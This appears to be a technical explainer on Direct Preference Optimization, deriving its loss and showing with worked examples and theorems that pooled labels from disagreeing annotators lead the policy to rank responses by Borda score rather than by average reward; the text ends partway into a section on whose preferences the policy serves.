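# What Direct Preference Optimization Learns When Annotators Disagree

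## How DPO turns people's comparisons into a policy

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. In this setting a language model is a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and draws its answer at random from that distribution. Developers first train the model on a large body of text and then, usually, on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. DPO then shifts the probabilities so that the responses people chose become more likely relative to the ones they rejected.

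DPO is still in ordinary use. *WildTrace* (2026) lists it with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the three usual parts of post-training. OpenAI offers DPO as a service, and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports using it to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) reports a DPO stage for both sizes of a fully open Swiss model.

Many of these recent runs, however, no longer use human choices. For their larger model, Xu and colleagues began with a fixed dataset. They collected responses from 24 models, had another language model score them, and paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model, describes pairs that its developers built so that one response was clearly worse. When one judge or one construction rule decides every pair, there are no annotators to disagree, so the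 difficulty arises with datasets in which many people made the choices.

### One comparison, and a model of how people choose

Each record in a DPO dataset contains a prompt $x$, the response the annotator chose, $y_w$ (the winner), and the response the annotator rejected, $y_l$ (the loser). One dataset in the 2023 paper consists of Reddit posts and candidate summaries. A record might contain a post by a man too nervous to sleep before proposing marriage, a one-line summary that the annotator chose, and a rejected longer summary that keeps his request for advice. Another dataset, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless, has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two replies and a label for the preferred one.

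Learning from such records takes an assumption about where choices come from. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a numerical score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

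Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the annotator chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. If the one-line summary has a reward of 2 and the longer one a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that annotators choose the one-line summary 73% of the time. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%.

Rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because only the gap matters. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards for a prompt. This is harmless, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, because two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy.

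### From rewards to a policy, and back

Suppose for a moment that the rewards are known. The aim that DPO shares with RLHF is a policy $\pi$ that earns high reward without straying far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy produces. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, which is the model before preference training. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring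 response or drift into kinds of text that no annotator compared, where the rewards are unreliable.

This problem has an exact solution. Moving the penalty inside the average and dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. The reward term can then merge with the reference policy into a single new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

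The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. The quantity left to minimise is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The probability it gives each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$.

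The formula is of little direct use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. RLHF works around it by trial and error, sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the policy. The step that makes DPO possible is to run the formula backwards and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. Any policy has one, whether or not anybody trained a reward model: with β at 0.1, a response that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference has an implicit reward of about 0.07, and one that is half as probable has about −0.07. The second term still contains the intractable $Z(x)$, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between them, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction of people's choices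 written entirely in terms of the policy. DPO adjusts the policy, now with trainable parameters θ, until that prediction fits the records as well as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$ is the implicit reward of a response under the policy being trained, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the records. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the rejected response currently has the higher implicit reward.

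The derivation assumes that the policy can become any distribution, but a real network is not that flexible. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites work showing that limits on the available policies can keep the implicit reward from matching the reward behind people's choices, even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. The paper itself studies the other possible failure, in which the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Disagreement between annotators is one possible cause.

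### What β does

Take two responses that are equally probable under the reference policy, with the reward gap of 1 from before, so that annotators choose the better one 73% of the time. The best policy multiplies the odds between them by $e^{1/\beta}$. Counting only these two responses, it gives the better one:

- 55% of the time at β = 5
- 73% at β = 1, the same as the annotators' own rate
- 88% at β = 0.5
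- more than 99.99% at β = 0.1

Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summaries. Xu and colleagues also used 0.1 in the stage where the model generates fresh responses as it trains. In their earlier stage, on a fixed dataset, they set β to 25 but applied it to log ratios divided by the length of the response. For a response of 250 tokens (word fragments), this is equivalent to a β of 0.1.

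So at a common setting, a response that wins 27% of comparisons almost disappears from the output. These figures describe the exact optimum, and a short training run may stop well before it. The shift toward the majority's choice is deliberate, though. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe some misconception, nobody wants a model that asserts it in half of its answers. That argument is persuasive for matters of fact, but much less so when the 27% simply want a different kind of answer.

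### Where the annotator drops out

The DPO loss includes a prompt, two responses, two policies and β, but no term for who made the choice. DPO inherits this omission from the Bradley-Terry model, where the reward depends only on the prompt $x$ and the response $y$. If one annotator prefers a short summary and another prefers a long one, the dataset gains two records with the winner and loser swapped, and DPO fits both as noisy observations of a single reward function.

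People disagreed in the 2023 paper's human evaluation. When they compared summaries from the DPO model with summaries from a model trained by reinforcement learning, they agreed with each other on 65% of judgments, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls what is missing "hidden context", a general term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the model that learns from that choice. Examples include the annotator's identity, momentary mood or carelessness, and the instruction the annotator was following. In Anthropic's dataset, some annotators compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and a developer who merges the two parts hides which standard applied.

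Pooled labels are comparisons from many annotators, merged without a record of who made each one. Sometimes the publisher has this information but leaves it out. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the creators of HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, first released only the mean of five annotators' scores and later added the individual annotations.

To reason about what pooling does, one needs a description of the people behind the labels. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, divide them into types. An annotator type is a group of annotators who share one reward function, $r_u(x,y)$ for type $u$; which type a given annotator belongs to may be unknown. Each type follows the Bradley-Terry model with its own rewards. If type $u$ makes up a share $w_u$ of the annotators, the rate at which the whole pool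 chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ is an average:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u w_u\, \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_1) - r_u(x,y_2)\big)$$

Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general reproduce such an average, even when every type fits the model perfectly. DPO then finds the closest fit it can. With unlimited data, that fit ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers a response to an alternative drawn from the comparison data. This ranking may differ from a ranking by average reward.

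Like DPO, RLHF ignores who made each comparison and assumes one reward function for everybody. It first trains a separate reward model on the same kind of records by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, then runs reinforcement learning against that model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) observes that the reward model's loss has the same form as the DPO loss, except that DPO uses an implicit reward instead of an explicit one.

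### Three readings of an even split

The loss of information is easiest to see with a single pair of responses. Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare A and B once, and 500 choose A.

Perhaps every annotator finds the two responses about equally good, so either would suit everyone. Each annotator's reward gap is then about zero, each choice is close to random, and the same person might well answer differently tomorrow.

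The annotators could instead form two camps of 500, one with a reward gap of 5 in favour of A and the other with a gap of 5 in favour of B. Each annotator then picks their favourite more than 99% of the time, but the pool still splits evenly, and either response now disappoints half of the people. The Bradley-Terry probability fits both this case and the previous one, because it can describe either one person's inconsistent choices or the mix of preferences in a crowd. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explicitly uses the second interpretation, treating each label as a random draw from the population.

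Alternatively, the annotators may have had no preference and answered because the task required an answer. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they are common in the data used to train language models. In one dataset, they found an annotator who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth learning, but object that the usual statistical models of choice cannot distinguish a weak preference from none. If an even split comes from non-attitudes, a developer can learn nothing from it about what people value.

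In all three cases, the training data contain 500 records with A as the winner and 500 with B, so the resulting policy is the same. If a share $s$ of the records favours A, and no other comparison bears on the pair, the DPO loss is lowest when the predicted probability that A wins equals $s$. When $s$ is one half, the two implicit rewards must be equal, so the trained policy keeps the reference policy's odds between A and B. If the reference policy made A four times as probable as B, so does the trained one. That is reasonable if the annotators are indifferent, but if they form two equal camps, one camp gets its preferred response four times as often as the other only because the reference policy already favoured that response.

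More detailed records could distinguish some of these cases, for instance by showing whether the same person gives the same answer twice. Letting annotators report ties would also help. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists variants of DPO that give ties their own probability. These variants need annotators to have a tie option, but *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets seldom include one.

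## Mathematical results: what one Bradley-Terry model learns from mixed annotators

DPO can match any split among annotators over a single pair of responses. With three or more responses to a prompt, disagreement can prevent an exact fit, because the gap between responses 1 and 3 must equal the gap between 1 and 2 plus the gap between 2 and 3. Any annotator type that follows the Bradley-Terry model meets this condition, but a mixture of such types usually does not.

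### Mixing breaks the Bradley-Terry model

An example from Shirali and colleagues has three responses and two equally common annotator types. Type A gives the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, while type B gives them 3, 9 and 4. The table below shows how often each type, and the pool as a whole, chooses the first response named in each row, along with the log-odds of the pooled rate. The log-odds of a rate $p$, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, invert the logistic function, so they give the reward gap that would produce that rate.

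| Comparison | Type A | Type B | Pool | Log-odds of pool | Best single fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% | −0.01 | 51.7% |
| 2 over 3 | 4.7% | 99.3% | 52.0% | 0.08 | 53.9% |
| 1 over 3 | 88.1% | 26.9% | 57.5% | 0.30 | 55.6% |

If one reward per response could explain the pooled preferences, the log-odds in the first two rows would add up to the log-odds in the third. They add up to 0.07, but the third is 0.30, so no three rewards can produce these rates.

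Each type passes this test on its own. The gaps are 5, −3 and 2 for type A, and −6, 5 and −1 for type B. But pooling averages the choice rates, not the gaps. The logistic function flattens at both ends, so gaps of 5 and 6 both become near-certain choices, and most of the information about their size is lost before the averaging.

Shirali and colleagues prove the general claim by comparing two products of rates around a cycle. The first multiplies the rates at which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, and the second multiplies the rates at which 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2, and 1 beats 3. The two products are equal under any Bradley-Terry model, but in the example they are 0.110 and 0.138.

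A mixture can fail to be a Bradley-Terry model even when the types agree on which response is best. Shirali and colleagues also mention a pair of types with rewards (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4), who rank the responses identically and differ only in how much they like the third. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of the third response over the first would equal the log-odds of the second over the first plus those of the third over the second. Here the former are 2.40 and the latter add up to 2.42. This error is too small to matter, but how badly the model fits depends on how much the types differ.

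Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the recorded comparisons instead of the annotators. They show that some Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are statistically independent, as when a developer draws the chosen response from a strong generator and the rejected one from a weak generator. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among chosen responses to its frequency among rejected ones. They warn that the model may be wrong for data in which someone made the chosen response by editing the rejected one. So a poor fit is not in itself evidence that annotators disagreed.

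### The closest single model

When no Bradley-Terry model fits, Pukdee and colleagues prove that training finds the closest one, in a specific sense of "closest". Suppose the pool picks the first response of a pair at rate $p$ and the model predicts $q$. The average loss on that pair is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q) \;=\; H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the loss that would remain if the prediction were perfect. It depends only on the annotators, so training cannot reduce it. The KL term is the same divergence that appears in DPO's penalty, except that it compares two predictions about a single choice instead of two policies. Adding up all the pairs $(i,j)$ gives

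$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; \text{constant} + \sum_{(i,j)} n_{ij}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)\big)$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the share of records that compare responses $i$ and $j$. With unlimited data, training therefore minimises the divergence between the pool's choice rates and the model's, and gives most weight to the pairs that annotators compared most often.

The last column of the table shows this closest fit when all three comparisons are equally common. The fit spreads the inconsistency evenly, making the first two rates 1.9 percentage points too high and the third 1.9 points too low. It also ranks response 1 above response 2, although the pool chose 2 slightly more often in direct comparisons.

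Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data with 16 items. They took choice rates that a Bradley-Terry model fits and altered them so that no Bradley-Terry model fits, but the closest one stays the same. Then they trained a small neural network on each version. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the same target in both cases, but the average error in the predicted choice rates was 2.8 percentage points on the original data and 6.6 on the altered data. This gap was between three and a little over four points at every sample size, starting from 128 comparisons, so more data improved the estimate of the closest model but did not remove the error caused by that model's poor fit to the altered data.

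### Why the fit ranks responses by Borda score

The closest model has a counterpart in elections called the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. The Borda score turns the same idea into a probability of winning a comparison.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks responses by this score, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO.

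Suppose that both responses in each record come independently from a distribution $D$ over the responses to a prompt. With unlimited data, consider what happens to the loss when the implicit reward of one response, $\hat r(y)$, rises slightly. On a comparison with $y'$, the loss changes at a rate equal to the predicted chance that $y$ wins minus the actual chance. At the optimum these changes must cancel, so for every response

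$$\sum_{y'} D(y')\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)\;=\;\sum_{y'} D(y')\,P(y\succ y')$$

The left side is the win rate the model predicts for $y$, and the right side is the win rate in the data, which is $y$'s Borda score. The model may be wrong about every pair, but its errors for each response average to zero. In the example, response 1 wins 53.6% of its comparisons with the other two, response 2 wins 51.1% and response 3 wins 45.2%, and the fitted model predicts exactly these win rates.

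The second step turns matching totals into a ranking. Define

$$F(t)=\sum_{y'} D(y')\,\sigma\big(t-\hat r(y')\big)$$

$F(t)$ is the predicted win rate of a hypothetical response with reward $t$. The function is the same for every response and always increases with $t$. Since $F(\hat r(y))$ equals the Borda score of $y$, a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher implicit reward.

The proof assumes unlimited data, so that the observed win rates are those of the whole population, and an unrestricted policy, which can raise or lower the implicit reward of one response without affecting the others. It also assumes that the two responses in a record are drawn independently. Without independence, predicted and observed win rates still match, but each response is compared with a different mix of responses, so $F$ is no longer the same for all of them. A response that annotators saw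 only beside very poor ones may then win most of its comparisons and still receive a modest reward, much as wins over beginners add little to a chess rating. Xu and colleagues departed from independence in this way when they paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one.

An optimum must also exist. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) states the condition for this, which goes back to a 1957 paper by Ford. The condition uses a graph with an arrow from one response to another whenever at least one annotator preferred the first. A unique optimum exists if the arrows lead from every response to every other, directly or through intermediate responses. If some group of responses never loses to the rest, the loss keeps falling as the gap in scores between the two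 groups grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The condition holds for 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of comparisons in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which many people judge the same responses.

Holliday and colleagues also trace the link between Bradley-Terry and Borda rankings to a 2009 paper by Anderson and others. They caution against treating DPO as simply a Borda election. The theorem concerns implicit rewards, but the policy's probabilities also depend on the reference policy, so the response with the highest Borda score can remain less likely than one the reference policy strongly favoured. The theorem also determines only the order of the rewards, not their spacing. Holliday and colleagues prove that DPO violates two axioms about adding voters to an election that the standard probabilistic version of Borda satisfies, and they checked their proofs in the verification software Lean.

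### Why this is not the average reward

Many people would expect a compromise between annotators to maximise their average reward, and Shirali and colleagues defend that target with a proof. Annotators' choices determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, weighted sums of the types' rewards are the only rules whose ranking never depends on those constants. Weighting every person equally then gives the average. The argument assumes that one person's reward can be added to another's, and Shirali and colleagues accept that how to combine rewards is ultimately a social question.

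In the three-response example, the average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4, so response 2 should rank first, but response 1 has the highest Borda score. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO would produce response 1 about 62% of the time and response 2 about 32%. A policy trained on the average reward would produce response 2 more than 99% of the time.

A single pair of responses shows why. Suppose half of the annotators prefer the first response by a margin of 4 and the other half prefer the second by a margin of 1. The average margin is 1.5 in favour of the first. If every annotator had that margin, they would choose the first response 82% of the time. Instead, the two halves choose it 98.2% and 26.9% of the time, which averages to 62.5%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this rate gives a margin of 0.51.

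If the enthusiasts' margin were 40 instead of 4, the average margin would rise to 19.5, but the pooled choice rate would rise only to 63.4%, which implies a margin of 0.55. An annotator who already chooses the first response almost every time can hardly show a stronger preference by choosing it more often.

A Taylor expansion shows how the error depends on disagreement. Let $\Delta_u$ be the reward gap between two responses for type $u$, and let $\bar\Delta$ be its average over annotators. Shirali and colleagues expand the pooled choice rate around that average:

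$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big]\;\approx\;\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u)$$

DPO would recover the average reward if the first term were the only one. The second term grows with the variance of the gap across annotators. The second derivative $\sigma''$ has the opposite sign to $\bar\Delta$, so to this order disagreement pulls the choice rate toward one half and makes a preference look weaker than it is on average.

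The approximation works well when annotators differ mildly. With margins of 2 and 1, it gives 80.6%, correct to one decimal place. With margins of 4 and −1, higher-order terms are no longer negligible, and it gives 52% when the true rate is 62.5%. An estimate of the variance could in principle correct the error, but pooled labels do not provide one. A later section explains why they cannot reveal the average reward at all.

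A weaker-looking preference would do little harm if every comparison shrank to the same degree, since the order of the responses would survive. Siththaranjan and colleagues turn this idea into a sufficient condition. In their model an annotator always chooses the response that is worth more to them at that moment, and momentary errors count as part of the hidden context. Take the difference between what a response is worth to a random annotator and what it is worth on average. If these deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each one, then the Borda ranking and the average-reward ranking agree. (A further technical condition ensures that small differences in average reward affect some choices.)

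The proof compares how often two responses win against each opponent. Because the deviations have the same distribution, the response with the higher average beats any third response at least as often as the other one does. It also wins more than half of the comparisons between the two, so its Borda score is higher.

Independent mistakes by otherwise similar people fit this condition quite well, but stable differences in taste generally do not. In the three-response example, the two types deviate from the average by 1.5 for response 1, by 4 for response 2 and not at all for response 3. Deviations are also likely to be correlated in practice, because someone who values one long answer more than most people do will probably value other long answers more too. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a correct ranking, so violating it makes a wrong ranking possible but not certain.

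One might still hope that the two rankings agree whenever a majority sides with the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues rule this out with a counterexample:

- One response is worth 10 to 60% of annotators and nothing to the rest, for an average of 6.
- Another is worth 3 to 90% of annotators and 1 to the others, for an average of 2.8.
- The last is worth 2 to everyone.

A majority of annotators prefer the first response to each of the others, and it also has the highest average reward. But the second response has a higher Borda score, 0.60 against 0.57, because annotators prefer it to the last response 90% of the time. A Borda ranking can therefore differ from both a majority vote on each pair and a ranking by average reward.

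Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, if the alternatives are equally likely, a response's Borda score is its percentile in each annotator's own ranking of all the responses, averaged over annotators. However disastrous someone finds a response, it can do no worse than last place in that person's ranking. This underweights a minority with a great deal at stake, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

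### The choice of comparison data changes the answer

The Borda score depends on the distribution $D$ of responses in the comparison data, whereas the definition of average reward does not. A developer who shows the same annotators a different selection of responses may therefore get a different ranking.

Shirali and colleagues show this with the types from the table. When response 3 makes up 2% of the responses in the data and the other two have equal shares, response 2 has the highest Borda score, because it narrowly beats response 1 in direct comparison and that comparison counts most towards the score. When the share of response 3 rises to 4%, response 1 has the highest score, because it beats response 3 more often than response 2 does. The switch happens at about 3.7%.

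The two responses are nearly tied both before and after this switch. The difference in implicit reward between response 1 and response 2 moves from about −0.004 to 0.0006, which would hardly change the policy even at β = 0.1. The effect is substantial when the data change more. If all three responses are equally common, the difference is 0.067, which at β = 0.1 makes response 1 about twice as likely as response 2 if the reference policy is uniform.

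More labels would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data on every pair. If all annotators shared one reward function, a single model could bring every KL term in the closest-fit theorem to zero at once, and the weights $n_{ij}$ would make no difference. With mixed annotators, reducing one term can increase another, so the weights determine which pairs the model gets right.

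Adding a response that nobody ranks first can have the same effect. When only responses 1 and 2 are available, response 2 has both the higher Borda score and the higher average reward. Shirali and colleagues then add a response with a reward of 2 for both types. The average rewards of the original two do not change, but with equal sampling response 1 now has a Borda score of 0.62 and response 2 has 0.55.

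The ranking also depends on annotators' choice sharpness κ, which measures how reliably they pick the response they value more. An annotator's choice rate is then $\sigma(\kappa\,\Delta_u)$, and all the figures so far use κ = 1. Shirali and colleagues find that when the three original responses are equally common, halving κ puts response 2 back on top. The winner can therefore change when annotators answer less carefully, even if their values stay the same.

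Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to estimate how often such reversals might occur outside constructed examples. They treated political leanings as annotator types, estimated each group's reward for every answer option from how often the group chose it, and calculated Borda scores under different sampling distributions. Changing the distribution could reorder the options in 306 questions (20%) and change the top option in 136. In half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the order.

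These results are calculated from survey answers, not measured in trained models, and the rewards depend on an assumed model of choice. Grouping people by party leaning is also coarse and may hide disagreement within each group. Still, the figures suggest that changing the sampling could have altered the order for one question in five, but not for the rest.

### What finite neural networks add

The Borda theorem assumes that the reward for each response can be adjusted independently. In practice, training a language model to prefer a polite refusal to a rude one will also change the probabilities of refusals that no annotator saw. Holliday and colleagues leave out this dependence to isolate the effects of aggregation. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, likewise describes the Borda result as a limiting case that is obscured in practice by sparse data and the need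 to generalise across prompts.

The data are very sparse, since a dataset such as Anthropic's has only one label per dialogue. An unrestricted policy would treat that label as a 100% win rate, and its implicit reward gap would grow without limit. A real model's gap stays finite because training ends and because its parameters are shared across prompts. With one label per dialogue, annotators mostly disagree indirectly, as when one prefers the shorter reply in one conversation and another prefers the longer reply in a different one. The model then probably averages the value of general features, such as length or tone, but the theorem does not determine which features it will use.

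If every annotator type gives one response a higher reward than another, the first also has the higher Borda score, so an unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit always respects that unanimous preference. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, review proofs that this guarantee fails when rewards must be a linear function of fixed features. The fit can then rank a response below one that every annotator likes less, and allowing polynomials of limited degree does not solve the problem. The failure arises because fixed features limit which rankings a linear reward can produce. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can produce only two of their six possible rankings. Large networks learn their own features and are much more flexible, so these proofs do not show how often a deployed model would make such an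 error.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO with a restricted policy can go wrong even without annotator disagreement. The paper proves that training still finds the closest fit in KL divergence, weighted by the number of comparisons, but only among the implicit rewards that the policy can express. In its example, a single reward function gives three responses rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and there is unlimited clean data. The policy has one parameter θ and assigns the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, respectively. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely.

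Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. To make the first more likely than the third, as the comparisons require, training has to increase θ, which also lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. With β at 1, its probability falls from 33% to 9%. The average reward falls from 2 under the untrained policy to about 1.85.

In this example, too, the outcome depends on which pairs the annotators compared, even though they all have the same preferences. So if a trained model's ranking changes with the sampling of pairs, the annotators may have disagreed, or the model may be unable to represent the preferences they share.

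## Calculated examples and worst-case bounds: whose preferences the policy serves

A policy trained on mixed annotators can fail to match any individual in several ways, and some matter much more than others. Call the policy that DPO would learn from one annotator type alone, with the same β and reference policy, that type's own policy. The shared policy may then have any of these properties:

- Its probabilities differ from those of every type's own policy.
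- It ranks the responses in an order that no type shares.
- Its most frequent response is nobody's favourite.
- It serves everyone poorly, in the sense that every type would earn much more reward under some other shared policy.

Serving everyone poorly is a serious fault in a policy, but producing new probabilities is hardly a fault by itself, because almost any compromise does that. Small examples can separate the four, because the exact optimum is easy to calculate when there are only a few responses. Unless noted, the reference policy is uniform, annotators have choice sharpness κ = 1, the data are unlimited and all pairs are equally common.

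### Two camps: when DPO blends and when it follows the majority

Suppose that 70% of annotators always choose a formal reply and 30% always choose a casual one. With a single pair, DPO can fit the pool's choice rate exactly, so the policy's odds in favour of the formal reply are

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 1 the policy replies formally 70% of the time. This matches the annotators as a group but no individual annotator, since each camp's own policy would give the same kind of reply every time. The policy's ranking and favourite in this example are still those of the majority. At β = 0.1 the odds in favour of the formal reply are about 4,784 to 1, and the casual reply falls to about 0.02% of the output.

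The table shows how often the policy gives the minority's reply for other splits and other values of β.

| Size of majority | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49.8% | 49% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| 55% | 49.0% | 45% | 40.1% | 11.8% |
| 60% | 48.0% | 40% | 30.8% | 1.7% |
| 70% | 45.8% | 30% | 15.5% | 0.02% |

DPO therefore blends the two replies when β is large or the camps are almost equal in size, and otherwise mostly follows the majority. It also blends them more when annotators are less decisive. If each annotator had a reward gap of 1 instead of being certain, the pool would choose the formal reply only 59% of the time, and at β = 0.1 the minority's reply would make up 2.3% of the output. A reference policy that strongly favours the casual reply would also increase the blending, but at β = 0.1 it would have to make that reply 4,784 times as likely as the formal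 one to produce an even split.

According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many prominent projects collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's verdict, which rules out a blend before training begins. The 70% majority becomes 100% in the training data, so the best-fitting reward gap is infinite and the policy moves towards the majority's reply at any β. With several responses, this procedure ranks them by how many others each one beats in a majority vote, which social choice theorists call the Copeland rule.

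At β = 1, the blended policy gives a randomly chosen person the kind of reply they want 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A policy that always followed the majority would raise this to 70%, but the minority would never get the kind of reply they want.

### Summary length: a compromise with a small following

Shirali and colleagues use an example with three equally common types to argue that DPO promotes mediocrity. The responses are a short, a medium and a long summary:

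- Type A likes long summaries, with rewards of 0, 1 and 4.
- Type B likes short ones, with rewards of 4, 1 and 0.
- Type C slightly prefers medium ones, with rewards of 0, 1 and 0.

The average rewards are 1.33, 1 and 1.33, so medium comes last. In comparisons between medium and short, types A and C choose medium 73.1% of the time and type B chooses it 4.7% of the time, which averages to 50.3%. By symmetry, medium also beats long 50.3% of the time, while short and long split evenly. The fitted reward of medium is therefore about 0.013 above the other two. At β = 1, this gives the following policies:

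| Policy | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pooled labels | 0.332 | 0.336 | 0.332 |
| Trained on the average reward | 0.368 | 0.264 | 0.368 |
| Equal mixture of the three types' own policies | 0.388 | 0.223 | 0.388 |
| Type A's own policy | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.936 |
| Type B's own policy | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Type C's own policy | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |

A single Bradley-Terry model fits these pooled choices perfectly, because short and long are tied and medium beats both at the same rate. A good fit therefore does not guarantee that the model's reward matches the average reward.

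DPO's favourite in this example, medium, is also type C's first choice, though only mildly. Type C shares DPO's full ranking, with medium first and the others tied, so only DPO's probabilities match no type's. The policy trained on the average reward ranks both short and long ahead of medium, which no type does.

Medium wins only narrowly at these settings. At β = 0.1, DPO produces it 36% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the policy trained on the average reward. The effect becomes strong when annotators choose more reliably. If κ is 2 instead of 1, medium wins 59% of its comparisons with either rival, and at β = 0.1 it makes up 95% of DPO's output. More careful annotators would push the policy further from the average reward, because a careful type C annotator almost always chooses the response they mildly prefer.

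### When the favourite is nobody's, and when everyone loses

In the previous section's example with three responses, DPO produced a ranking that neither type of annotator holds. One type ranked response 1 first, response 3 second and response 2 last, and the other type reversed that order. DPO put response 3 last, although its top response was still one type's favourite.

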